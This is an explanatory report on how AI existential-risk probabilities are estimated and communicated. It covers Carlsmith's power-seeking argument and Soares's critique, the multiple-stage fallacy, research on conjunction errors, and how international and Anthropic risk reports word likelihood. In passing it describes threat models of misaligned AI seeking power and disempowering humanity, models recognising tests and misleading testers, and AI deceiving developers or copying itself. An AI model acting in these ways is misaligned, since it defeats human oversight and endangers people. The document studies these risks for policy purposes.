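Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, was among the most pessimistic reviewers. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which merges the six steps into three:

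| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed systems disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's, and the last step contributes more to the gap than any other. They disagree partly about near misses. Soares thinks an AI system is unlikely to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the world probably won't get a warning on that scale. He also doubts that a warning would help. He calls COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicts that governments still won't stop risky research on viruses.

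In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith found the virus example fairly compelling but pointed to nuclear power, where much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl provoked a strong reaction. He thought if an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, many countries would ban similar research or threaten war to stop it. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might be enough, but he didn't expect one of that size. Officials can investigate this factual disagreement, for example by studying how governments have responded to past accidents.

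### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objected to the method, drawing on an argument that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made about a forecast of the 2016 US presidential election.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to survive, such as an early "free-for-all" and the accumulation of delegates. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

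By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low forecast in 2015 might not have been crazy, but he objected that Silver had probably judged the later stages as they looked in 2015, when he should have assumed that Trump had already passed the first four.

He named three errors that tend to occur together. People multiply stand-alone probabilities where they need conditional ones, and even those who know the rule find it hard to imagine how much a series of surprises would change their minds. They forget that an outcome can come about in several ways. They also prefer moderate figures, because "95%" sounds arrogant, so each added stage lowers the total, and someone who wants a low answer can get one by listing more stages.

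Soares expressed the third fault as a formula. If people assign about 50% to every step to seem reasonably uncertain, the total for *n* steps is about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three steps give about 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

It is hard to test whether dividing an argument into steps distorts the total. Carlsmith got about 5% from both the six-step and the three-step version, although the formula predicts an eightfold difference. But he wrote the short version after getting used to the long one and deliberately kept his answers consistent, so the match is weak evidence that the steps didn't distort his estimate. When Soares quickly filled in the six steps with 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, his total fell from 77% to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that the steps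 were distorting his estimate too.

Silver's forecast is also a weaker example than it seems. If he had used the markets' 74% for the last two stages combined and kept 50% for each of the first four, his total would have been 4.6%, three times as high but still very low. To give Trump a good chance, he would also have needed higher probabilities for the early stages.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) defends estimating a probability in steps, after Yudkowsky called Kaufman's use of the method ridiculous. Kaufman had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. He pointed out that his figures were conditional. For example, he had estimated the chance that a cryonics company would fail given that society had not collapsed first. He also denied that he was looking for a low number, since he wanted cryonics to work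 and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

Kaufman's best evidence is that businesses use this method all the time. An online shop might find that 10% of visitors open a product page, 20% of those put something in the basket, and half of those pay, so 1% of visitors buy something. He says such estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly. But the shop can count the people who reached each stage and see what they did next, so its conditional probabilities are measurements. AI forecasters have no set of past cases showing how often a world with misaligned AI recovers. Kaufman admits that imagining a run of surprises is really hard and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

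### A hard world and an easy world

The chain rule for multiplying probabilities is correct, but people can put the wrong numbers into it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps: AI systems turn out misaligned, they cause serious damage, and people fail to regain control. We don't know whether we live in a "hard" world, where each step has a probability of 90%, or an "easy" world, where each has a probability of 10%. The two worlds are equally probable, and the steps are independent within each.

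Taken alone, each step has a probability of 50%, the average of 90% and 10%. Multiplying the three gives 12.5%. To get the right answer, imagine 2,000 possible futures, half of them in each world:

| | Hard world | Easy world | Total | Share that passed this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | – |
| After step 1 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After step 2 | 810 | 10 | 820 | 82% |
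| After step 3 | 729 | 1 | 730 | 89% |

Catastrophe happens in 730 of the 2,000 futures, or 36.5%, almost three times the naive answer. The chain rule gives the same result if we multiply the conditional probabilities of 50%, 82% and 89%. These probabilities rise because each step that happens is evidence that we are in the hard world. The chance that we are rises from 50% to 90% after step 1, and to nearly 99% after step 2.

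With six steps, the naive answer is 1.6% and the correct answer is 26.6%. Assigning 89% to a late step is correct here, though it may sound reckless to someone trained to avoid overconfidence.

The error grows with the difference between the two worlds. If the probabilities were 60% and 40% instead of 90% and 10%, the correct answer for three steps would be 14%, and few people would care about the difference from 12.5%. Critics who invoke the fallacy therefore need to say what the steps have in common and how strongly that shared factor affects them.

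In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggested a few candidates, including very rapid progress in AI and general incompetence in governments and companies. He also said he had been considering revising step 5, because the worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may be largely the same as those where people lose control. But he saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when the technology arrives or how well society responds.

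One step can also make a later step less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster would show that earlier precautions had failed, which suggests that institutions may fail to prevent the next one. But it might frighten governments into acting. If the second effect is stronger, people are less likely to lose control of AI after a disaster than if AI became equally powerful without one. In that case, a forecaster who ignores the connection will overestimate the total probability.

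Forecasters can handle a shared cause by making it part of the argument. In the example, someone who finds it hard to imagine step 3 after two surprises can estimate the chance of a hard world, estimate the steps within each world, and average the results. Carlsmith similarly says that a good formulation turns the underlying factors into premises.

### Is the argument really disjunctive?

Another objection is that there are many more ways to reach catastrophe than to survive, so an honest argument would list the things that must go right. In Soares's example, humanity's survival to 2070 might require at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Moderate estimates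 therefore produce a high risk of catastrophe when the argument lists conditions for survival, even though they produce a low risk when it lists steps towards catastrophe.

Carlsmith had already written versions of his argument in positive terms, but these did not answer Soares's objection. They list six ways to survive, since humanity is safe if any one of the six steps fails. Carlsmith says he meant them to address a different problem, that people may give low probabilities to any claim because doubt seems virtuous.

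In reply to the new example, he said that people might survive without all three conditions. For example, a mediocre research culture could still solve an easy problem. If humanity certainly survives when all three conditions hold, and has even a 50% chance when they do not, the overall chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61%, rather than 22.5%. Soares's list supports a low chance of survival only if every item on it is necessary. The same test applies to Carlsmith's list of steps to catastrophe.

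Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, thinks we should ask what state of the world would make an AI catastrophe very improbable, just as good board game players ask what position would make them fairly sure of winning. It would have to be a world in which no company, government or criminal group deploys a system that takes over. Someone who pictures a single system and asks whether it will go wrong is likely to underestimate the danger.

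If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. Step 4 of Carlsmith's argument allows for this by referring to "some" deployed systems, but a reader can easily miss the word. Carlsmith agreed that the report could have stressed the need for such a state, though he thought Lifland's framing covered too much else, including people misusing AI that works as intended.

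Lifland gave the six steps probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at about 35–40%, so the routes outside the six steps added 5 to 10 percentage points. That is less than the 25-point difference between his total for the six steps and Carlsmith's. Carlsmith likewise doubts that the cases he left out make up close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI, since almost any story of that kind involves powerful systems, enormous damage and a loss of control.

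Disjunctive arguments can mislead in the opposite direction. If the three steps in the two-worlds example were instead three separate routes, each sufficient for catastrophe, someone who treated them as independent 50% chances would put the risk at 87.5%. The correct figure is 63.5%, because in the easy world all three routes usually fail together. An advocate who lists ten ways for AI to destroy humanity and combines their probabilities as if they were independent makes the same error as a sceptic who does this with ten obstacles.

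### When does dividing the argument help?

An argument depends on its steps whether or not it is divided into them. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith told early critics that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. His example of a truly conjunctive forecast is that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, a forecast nobody should estimate in one go.

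The choice of steps matters, though, and it is partly arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument in slightly different claims. One is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, which leaves out the trillion-dollar threshold in his step 4. People could reasonably give this claim a much higher probability than step 4 without disagreeing with him.

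Dividing an argument into steps is useful when each step is necessary, or nearly so, and when people have different evidence about different steps. Carlsmith's division meets both conditions fairly well. A minister can ask technical experts how hard it is to train a system not to seek power, and ask historians and political scientists how governments would react to a disaster.

The product deserves less trust, especially when it is tiny. The philosopher David Thorstad's answers included 0.1% for step 3 and 0.5% for step 5, and multiplying all his answers gives 0.00002%, or one in five million. Suppose he allowed a 1% chance that his whole approach to the subject was wrong, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if so. That alone would contribute 0.05%, which is 2,500 times his total. A very small product shows that someone strongly doubts several steps, but it is almost no guide to the real size of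 the risk, because doubts about the argument itself will be larger than the product.

A decision-maker who receives a probability calculated by multiplying steps should therefore also ask its author for a direct estimate of the same event. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave steps that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%, and one of his objections was the multiple-stage fallacy. The gap doesn't show which figure is better, but it is a reason to ask whether he thinks the steps share a cause, had other routes to the outcome in mind, or found the high conditional probabilities hard to write down.

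Even so, dividing the argument into steps cannot explain most of the disagreement about AI risk. Soares's estimate fell by 8 percentage points when he moved from three steps to six, but his estimate and Carlsmith's differed by 72 points when both used the same three steps.

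## How do people judge a chain of uncertain steps?

A minister who reads a six-step argument for an AI catastrophe will probably judge the argument as a whole rather than multiply six probabilities. Psychologists have found two tendencies in such judgements, which can bias estimates in opposite directions. A sequence of events told as a story tends to seem more probable than it is, even though each added event makes it less probable. And when an author lists several ways for something to happen, or several ways for it to fail, readers' estimates tend to move towards the side with the longer list. These errors mostly occur when people don't multiply at all, unlike the multiple-stage fallacy, in which they multiply the wrong numbers.

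### Detail makes a story more believable

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described this fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

They tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.)

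Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody knowingly ranked the longer story above the shorter one. The invasion seems to have given the second group a reason for the break that the first group had not thought of or taken seriously. It isn't clear which group was more accurate. The second may have found the story too convincing, or the first may have estimated too low because it overlooked a way the break could happen. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can be useful for stimulating the imagination. But a decision-maker also usually sees only one version of an argument, and her estimate may depend on how much detail its author included.

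Stories are most persuasive when one event helps to explain another. In a different experiment, students read about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack at all. When the person over 55 was instead an unrelated man, Mr G., only 29% made the equivalent mistake. AI risk arguments also have closely linked steps, so they are the kind of story that invites this error.

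In the best-known of these experiments, 85% of 142 students said that Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination as a student, was more likely to be a bank teller and active feminist than to be a bank teller. Some critics think people in such experiments misunderstand the question rather than the probabilities. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. But doctors made the same mistake about patients, rating an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 doctors whether they had taken a single symptom to mean the patient's only symptom, and 60 said they had not.

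Researchers have found the conjunction fallacy in many studies over at least 40 years, but its frequency varies widely. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report that it occurs in 80% or more of judgements about some events and very rarely for others. They think people roughly follow probability theory, but with random noise in their estimates. If a story has a probability of 9% and one of its parts has a probability of 10%, a little noise will often make the story seem more likely than the part. This makes it hard to predict how much a particular AI scenario would inflate a reader's estimate.

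### Averaging instead of multiplying

People also overestimate the probability of a chain when they know the probability of every step. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases, their estimates stayed too close to the probability of the individual events. For example, if 90% of the marbles in a bag are red and you draw seven, putting each one back, the chance that all seven are red is only 48%. If 10% are red, the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven draws is 52%.

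Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed volunteers sets of three spinners, each a disc with a black sector, and asked for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black. Another group saw three percentages instead. The format made no consistent difference, and the average answers were far too high:

| Probability of each event | Correct probability of all three | Average answer |
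|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8% |

The chance that several events all happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, but only 22% of participants followed this basic rule in all 12 of their answers. Fischhoff then used the three spinners to represent the steps of a realistic risk argument: the chance that a landfill would leak toxic chemicals, the chance that someone would be exposed to them, and the chance that this person would fall ill. The answers were about as inaccurate as before.

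Many people seem to average the steps. Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, gave 766 people recruited online a legal dispute about a house with faulty plumbing. To win, the buyer had to prove either two claims or four. On average, participants put the probability that he had proved his case at 66% with two claims and 68% with four. They did take the details into account, since their average was 82% when the evidence was strong and 53% when it was weak.

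In a later study, Irvine told 251 people the probabilities of two independent claims in each of 12 legal cases, then checked which rule best matched each person's answers. Averaging was the best match for 139 people and multiplying for only 21. A short lesson on probability beforehand helped a little. Of the people who received it, 12% multiplied, compared with 4% of those who did not. The legal setting may explain part of this result, since some jurors could think that a buyer who proves each claim should win even if the combined probability is low. But people also overestimated combined probabilities with Fischhoff's spinners, which had no legal setting.

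Averaging would be very misleading in an AI risk argument. Carlsmith's six probabilities average 64% but multiply to about 5%, while those of the superforecasters average 50% but multiply to 0.2%. A reader who averaged would think the two nearly agreed, because one very improbable step lowers an average much less than it lowers a product. Adding a step can also raise the average. Carlsmith's first five steps average 58%, and his sixth, at 95%, raises this to 64% while slightly lowering the product.

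Averaging doesn't explain every error. An average can't be higher than the highest figure, but in one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 48% of the students ranked a combination as more likely than either of its parts. The combination was that a runner would finish a mile in under four minutes and run the second half in under 1:55. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) also concluded that people use several different strategies.

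Even when people know more about the individual steps, they may still overestimate the probability of the whole chain. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave participants more experience with the separate events. The participants' estimates for combinations of events then followed the correct answers more closely, but were still too high.

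### Longer lists change the estimate

Suppose an author lists the ways in which a catastrophe could happen. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains why the list can change a reader's estimate even if it contains no new evidence. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

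support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Replacing a general description with a list of specific cases, which the theory calls "unpacking", tends to increase its total support.

Suppose that, for a legislator, "AI will cause a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "AI will not cause a catastrophe" has a support of 9. She judges the probability of catastrophe to be 10%. If an advocate divides the catastrophe into misuse and loss of control, each with a support of 0.8, the total support rises to 1.6 and her estimate rises to 15%. If a sceptic instead lists ways to avoid catastrophe, such as slow technical progress, successful alignment and strict regulation, and this raises the support for "no catastrophe" from 9 to 15, her estimate falls from 10% to 6%. These numbers are invented, but Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that estimates move in both directions. The effect was weaker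 when people judged how often something happens instead of its probability.

A conjunctive argument could therefore raise or lower readers' estimates of the risk. Carlsmith's six steps may make catastrophe seem more probable if readers see them as a story about how humanity loses control, but less probable if they see them as six obstacles to catastrophe.

*The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues) reports that people's probabilities for a claim and its denial sometimes total more than 100% and sometimes less. Support theory implies that they should add up to 100%, so it isn't entirely accurate.

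A similar effect appears in fault trees, which are diagrams engineers use to sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found that people barely noticed what a tree had left out. For example, a diagram of reasons why a car won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel, the ignition and "all other problems". If someone deletes the ignition branch, its probability should move to "all other problems", but readers are likely to move too little of it. People also judged a branch to be more important when it was split in two. However, adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects, so a longer description does not always change people's estimates much.

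A diagram that divides AI risk into two branches, misuse and loss of control, may lead readers to neglect other routes to harm. Splitting loss of control into "AI deceives its developers" and "AI copies itself to other computers" could make it seem more important to readers, even if the evidence hasn't changed.

People may underestimate the chance that at least one of several routes leads to an outcome, even when they can see every route. In Fischhoff's experiments, volunteers judged 12 individual spinners fairly accurately. Their own figures implied a 99.6% chance that at least one arrow would stop in the black area, but on average they estimated 67%. Listing the routes can therefore raise a reader's estimate but still leave it too low.

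### When two advisers both say "likely"

Decision-makers also have to combine several forecasts of the same event, which works differently from combining the steps in a chain. If two independent steps each have a 60% probability, the probability that both happen is 36%. When two advisers each give a single event a 60% probability, however, a combined estimate of 60% or more may be justified.

In *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022) ran eight experiments with 7,334 people to study how people combine several forecasts of the same event. People tended to average numerical forecasts but were more likely to treat verbal ones as if they added up. In one study, two financial advisers both said that a share price was "rather likely" to rise, which was 7 on a 10-point scale. Gaertig's business school, Chicago Booth, reports that more than 29% of participants who saw these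 forecasts chose 8, 9 or 10 for their own, compared with just over 10% of those who saw numerical forecasts.

The wording seems to matter more than whether the probability is high or low. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, repeated the share-price experiment with 597 people and added two phrases. Participants took "a chance" to mean about 42% and "not completely certain" to mean about 52%. Their estimates rose when a second adviser repeated "a chance" but fell when a second adviser repeated "not completely certain". A repeated number also raised estimates, but by less than a repeated positive phrase.

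A forecast more extreme than both advisers' forecasts can be reasonable if the advisers have different evidence. Suppose you start at 50%, and each adviser has a separate piece of evidence that would alone move you to 60%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together they give odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If both advisers rely on the same piece of evidence, you should stay at 60%.

People can take this difference into account when it is obvious. *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (Strueder and Windschitl, 2024) asked 241 people to predict tennis doubles matches using identical forecasts from two scouts. Participants moved further towards certainty when each scout had watched a different player than when both had watched the whole team. They also moved further when the forecasts were given in words rather than numbers. In a second study, where the scouts disagreed slightly, words still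 led to larger movements on average but did not significantly change how many people moved towards certainty.

A minister whose three advisers have all read the same report may not know that their opinions share a source. If each tells her that catastrophe is "unlikely", she may conclude that it is very unlikely, although the second and third opinions add almost no evidence. Numerical probabilities would probably reduce the risk of this mistake, but she would still need to ask what evidence each adviser used.

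None of these experiments shows how people combine several "likely" steps. In a study of 399 people, Irvine did test verbal probabilities for the separate claims in a legal case. Few people multiplied the probabilities, though answers were less erratic when people translated each word into a number on the same page.

### Which layout works best?

None of the experiments in this section tested ministers or civil servants, and none used an AI risk argument. The choice of layout therefore depends on evidence from other subjects and readers:

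| Layout | Closest evidence | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Prose narrative | Invasion and flood forecasts | A plausible cause makes the outcome seem more probable |
| Table of steps with the product stated | Spinners and legal claims, without a stated product | The product may seem surprisingly low |
| Tree of counts | Survey questions about 100 people | Imagined cases may look like real data |
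| Diagram with alternative routes | Fault trees | Readers overlook missing routes |

Of the ways to communicate an overall probability, prose has the clearest evidence against it. Besides the forecasters in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of disasters in 1983. The average estimate was higher for a Californian earthquake causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people (3.1%) than for such a flood somewhere in North America (2.2%). Officials still need prose to understand how one step could lead to another, but they shouldn't have to infer the overall probability from it.

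A table of steps shows which ones are doubtful, but readers are likely to overestimate the combined probability unless the author states it. Fischhoff recommended showing people the low combined probability. He based his landfill experiment on a survey sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which used one spinner for exposure to hazardous waste, another for death after exposure, and a third for the combined risk. Members of the public in focus groups had said they were satisfied with this format, but Fischhoff's results suggest that many would have misjudged the combined risk without the third spinner. He expected the stated figure to surprise many readers, and he did not know whether they would reject one of the figures, become confused or learn how the probabilities combine. An author who gives a combined probability should therefore also explain why it is so much lower than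 the probabilities of most of the steps.

Counts may make that explanation easier. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher, because the second group is part of the first, but 65% of students gave a higher one. The share fell to 25% when students were asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead, and to 11% when they also estimated how many were over 55.

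This is the best result for any of the layouts, but the task was much simpler than an AI risk argument. It involved two overlapping groups, and the researchers measured only whether students gave an impossible answer. A student could avoid that error and still be far from the correct figure. The men in the survey were also a group that someone could count.

Of 1,000 imagined futures, 208 would remain after the first three steps of Carlsmith's argument, and 51 would end in existential catastrophe. A tree diagram with the count at every step would show readers where most of the futures drop out, but whoever presents it has to make clear that the counts come from one person's judgement, not from observed cases.

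A diagram can show an argument with several routes better than a single chain can. The fault-tree results suggest giving "other routes" its own branch and probability, and not dividing one route more finely than the rest without a good reason. The author should also state the combined probability, because people tend to underestimate how quickly it grows as routes are added.

Officials might do better than students with any of these layouts, but subject expertise does not seem to be enough, given how the doctors and professional forecasters performed. Training in statistics may help more. When people rated the two descriptions of Linda separately, 82% of undergraduates made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Researchers could test officials directly and fairly easily by giving them the same steps and probabilities in different layouts,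 asking for the overall probability, and comparing their answers with the product.

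## Do AI risk reports give probabilities, and should they?

The main international report on AI risk describes the evidence but gives no headline probability of catastrophe. Individual researchers tend to give a percentage but say little about its basis, and at least one leading AI company describes the risk in words such as "low". The evidence behind these numbers is poor, and some critics say governments should ignore probabilities of human extinction from AI because nobody can justify them. But a government that ignores them still has to act on some view of how large the risk is.

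### The international assessment

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. It grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), explains that governments wanted a clear understanding of the risks so that institutions could act in proportion to the risks' "severity and likelihood". Yet its executive summary gives no probability for any of them.

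On loss of control, for example, the summary states that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", though they are improving in relevant areas. It states this as fact, without a likelihood or confidence level. The claim also describes old systems, because the writers used evidence published before December 2025. The same paragraph gives a reason for doubt: models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities. An IPCC author would have had to decide how far that lowered confidence in the finding.

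The summary assigns no numerical ranges to the probability words it uses. It states that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that it is "plausible" that progress by 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Because "plausible" applies to all three outcomes, it doesn't help a minister decide which one to plan for.

Bengio and colleagues are more informative about evidence, and in effect they rate both the evidence and the level of agreement. They write that some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, have "robust empirical evidence", while the evidence for others comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also report that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs.

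The shorter updates between editions follow the same pattern. In the first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) discuss a few studies in which models recognised a test and misled the testers. They note that the evidence comes mainly from laboratories, with "significant uncertainty about the implications" for real use. In the foreword to the second, Bengio (2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) writes that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are" at preventing harm. Both remarks describe the state of the evidence without giving a probability.

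Disagreement among experts probably explains much of this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the report's first edition, which found broad consensus that the AI of the time could not cause a loss of control. Agreement about the next several years was low, in the IPCC's terms. Some experts thought a loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and some saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

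The 2026 edition's senior advisers include Hinton, who puts the danger at 10–20%, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thinks such figures are useless for policy. The two would struggle to agree on a percentage, but the report could have printed the range of expert estimates without endorsing any of them. Its writers don't object to forecasts in general, since they worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict events, to include forecasts of AI capabilities.

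Readers can easily mistake a judgement about evidence for a likelihood. A more recent review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), scores studies on whether they measured the right thing, covered it fully and applied outside the laboratory. It turns the scores into ratings of "plausibility", and the overall rating is weak. An official would naturally take "weak plausibility" to mean that loss of control is improbable, but the paper warns that the rating reflects immature testing methods and is "not a determination that loss-of-control risk is low".

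### What a company means by "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of an Anthropic model taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6, and in a later assessment called the risk very low but higher than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

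These verdicts are useful because they show whether the risk is rising or falling. But a change from "very low" to "low" could mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 1% to 5%, and a board might respond very differently to each.

"Risk" also differs from likelihood because it usually includes how bad the outcome would be. Some claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) are about likelihood, such as that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about "expected harm", which is probability multiplied by damage. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing 10,000 both have an expected harm of 1,000 deaths, so a reader cannot tell from "low expected harm" how probable a disaster is.

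*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the argument about misalignment as the most formal of the August report's three main parts. The argument has eight main claims and gives its verdicts in words. One claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely", which means roughly that a model probably does not have unnoticed dangerous tendencies across most situations. Four kinds of evidence support this: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the models actually received, and tests of the finished models. Taken separately, two of these make such misalignment only "unlikely" and the other two "somewhat unlikely".

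It can be reasonable to get "very unlikely" from weaker verdicts. Suppose we start at 50%, and let "unlikely" mean that a line of evidence would by itself lower the figure to 25% (odds of 1 to 3) and "somewhat unlikely" that it would lower it to 40% (odds of 2 to 3). These numbers are invented. If the four lines are independent, we can multiply the odds:

1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/81

That is a probability of about 5%. But if all four lines depend on the same kind of test, and the models can recognise that test, the right figure may be no better than 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a report gives its confidence only in words, readers cannot work out how much the final verdict depends on the lines being independent.

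Anthropic came closest to using both scales when it assessed the risk of AI automating research and development. In August it rated this risk "low" but was less confident in the rating than in previous reports, according to a news story carried by the trading platform Webull. Its confidence fell because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", so they no longer registered improvements in the models. The IPCC similarly lowered its confidence about the Atlantic circulation in 2019. But readers learn only that Anthropic's confidence fell, not how high it was to begin with.

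Outside reviewers can help a decision-maker judge how well a risk report supports its conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." A reader can accept this criticism of the argument without concluding that the risk is high.

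The weight a review deserves depends on what the reviewers could see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review of the August report "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. A minister who hears only that "independent experts reviewed the assessment" would probably imagine a more thorough review.

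### One researcher's 10%

Anthropic's "low" rating is compatible with its employee Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Anthropic was assessing the models it had already built, while Hubinger, one of the two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report, was predicting what AI might do in the future. He too thinks that current risks are low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

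The estimate changed as journalists reported it. "Greater than 10 percent" sets only a lower limit, so it could mean 11% or 60%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the lower limit in its headline, but Maxwell's headline changed it to 10%. Her summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which would make it a forecast for a world without adequate precautions. The technology site Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) jokingly credited the story to its "shared-personal-beliefs dept.", accurately identifying the evidence as personal belief.

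In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that when Anthropic's head of alignment science gives a percentage for existential risk from AI, it implies expertise and data that nobody has. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study infected populations and compare earlier outbreaks, but no one has seen AI cause an extinction or has a track record of predicting one. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and thinks researchers should explain how things could go wrong without "a made-up probability".

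He is right about the way many people interpret the number. But leaving it out also has a drawback, because speakers with very different probabilities in mind can all say that AI "poses serious risks". Hubinger could have kept the number and added that it was a personal judgement not backed by a track record.

These are typical phrases from the official reports, from Anthropic and from Hubinger:

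| Source | Phrase | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | Stated as fact, for current systems only | None |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | "significant uncertainty about the implications" | None | Informal, about evidence |
| Bengio, 2025 | "often uncertain how effective current measures are" | None | Informal, about evidence |
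| Bowman and colleagues, 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | In words, mixed with severity | None |
| Webull on Anthropic, 2026 | "low", but "less confident" than before | In words, mixed with severity | Direction of change only |
| Hubinger, 2026 | "greater than 10 percent" | A lower limit | None |

### Could AI researchers borrow the climate terms?

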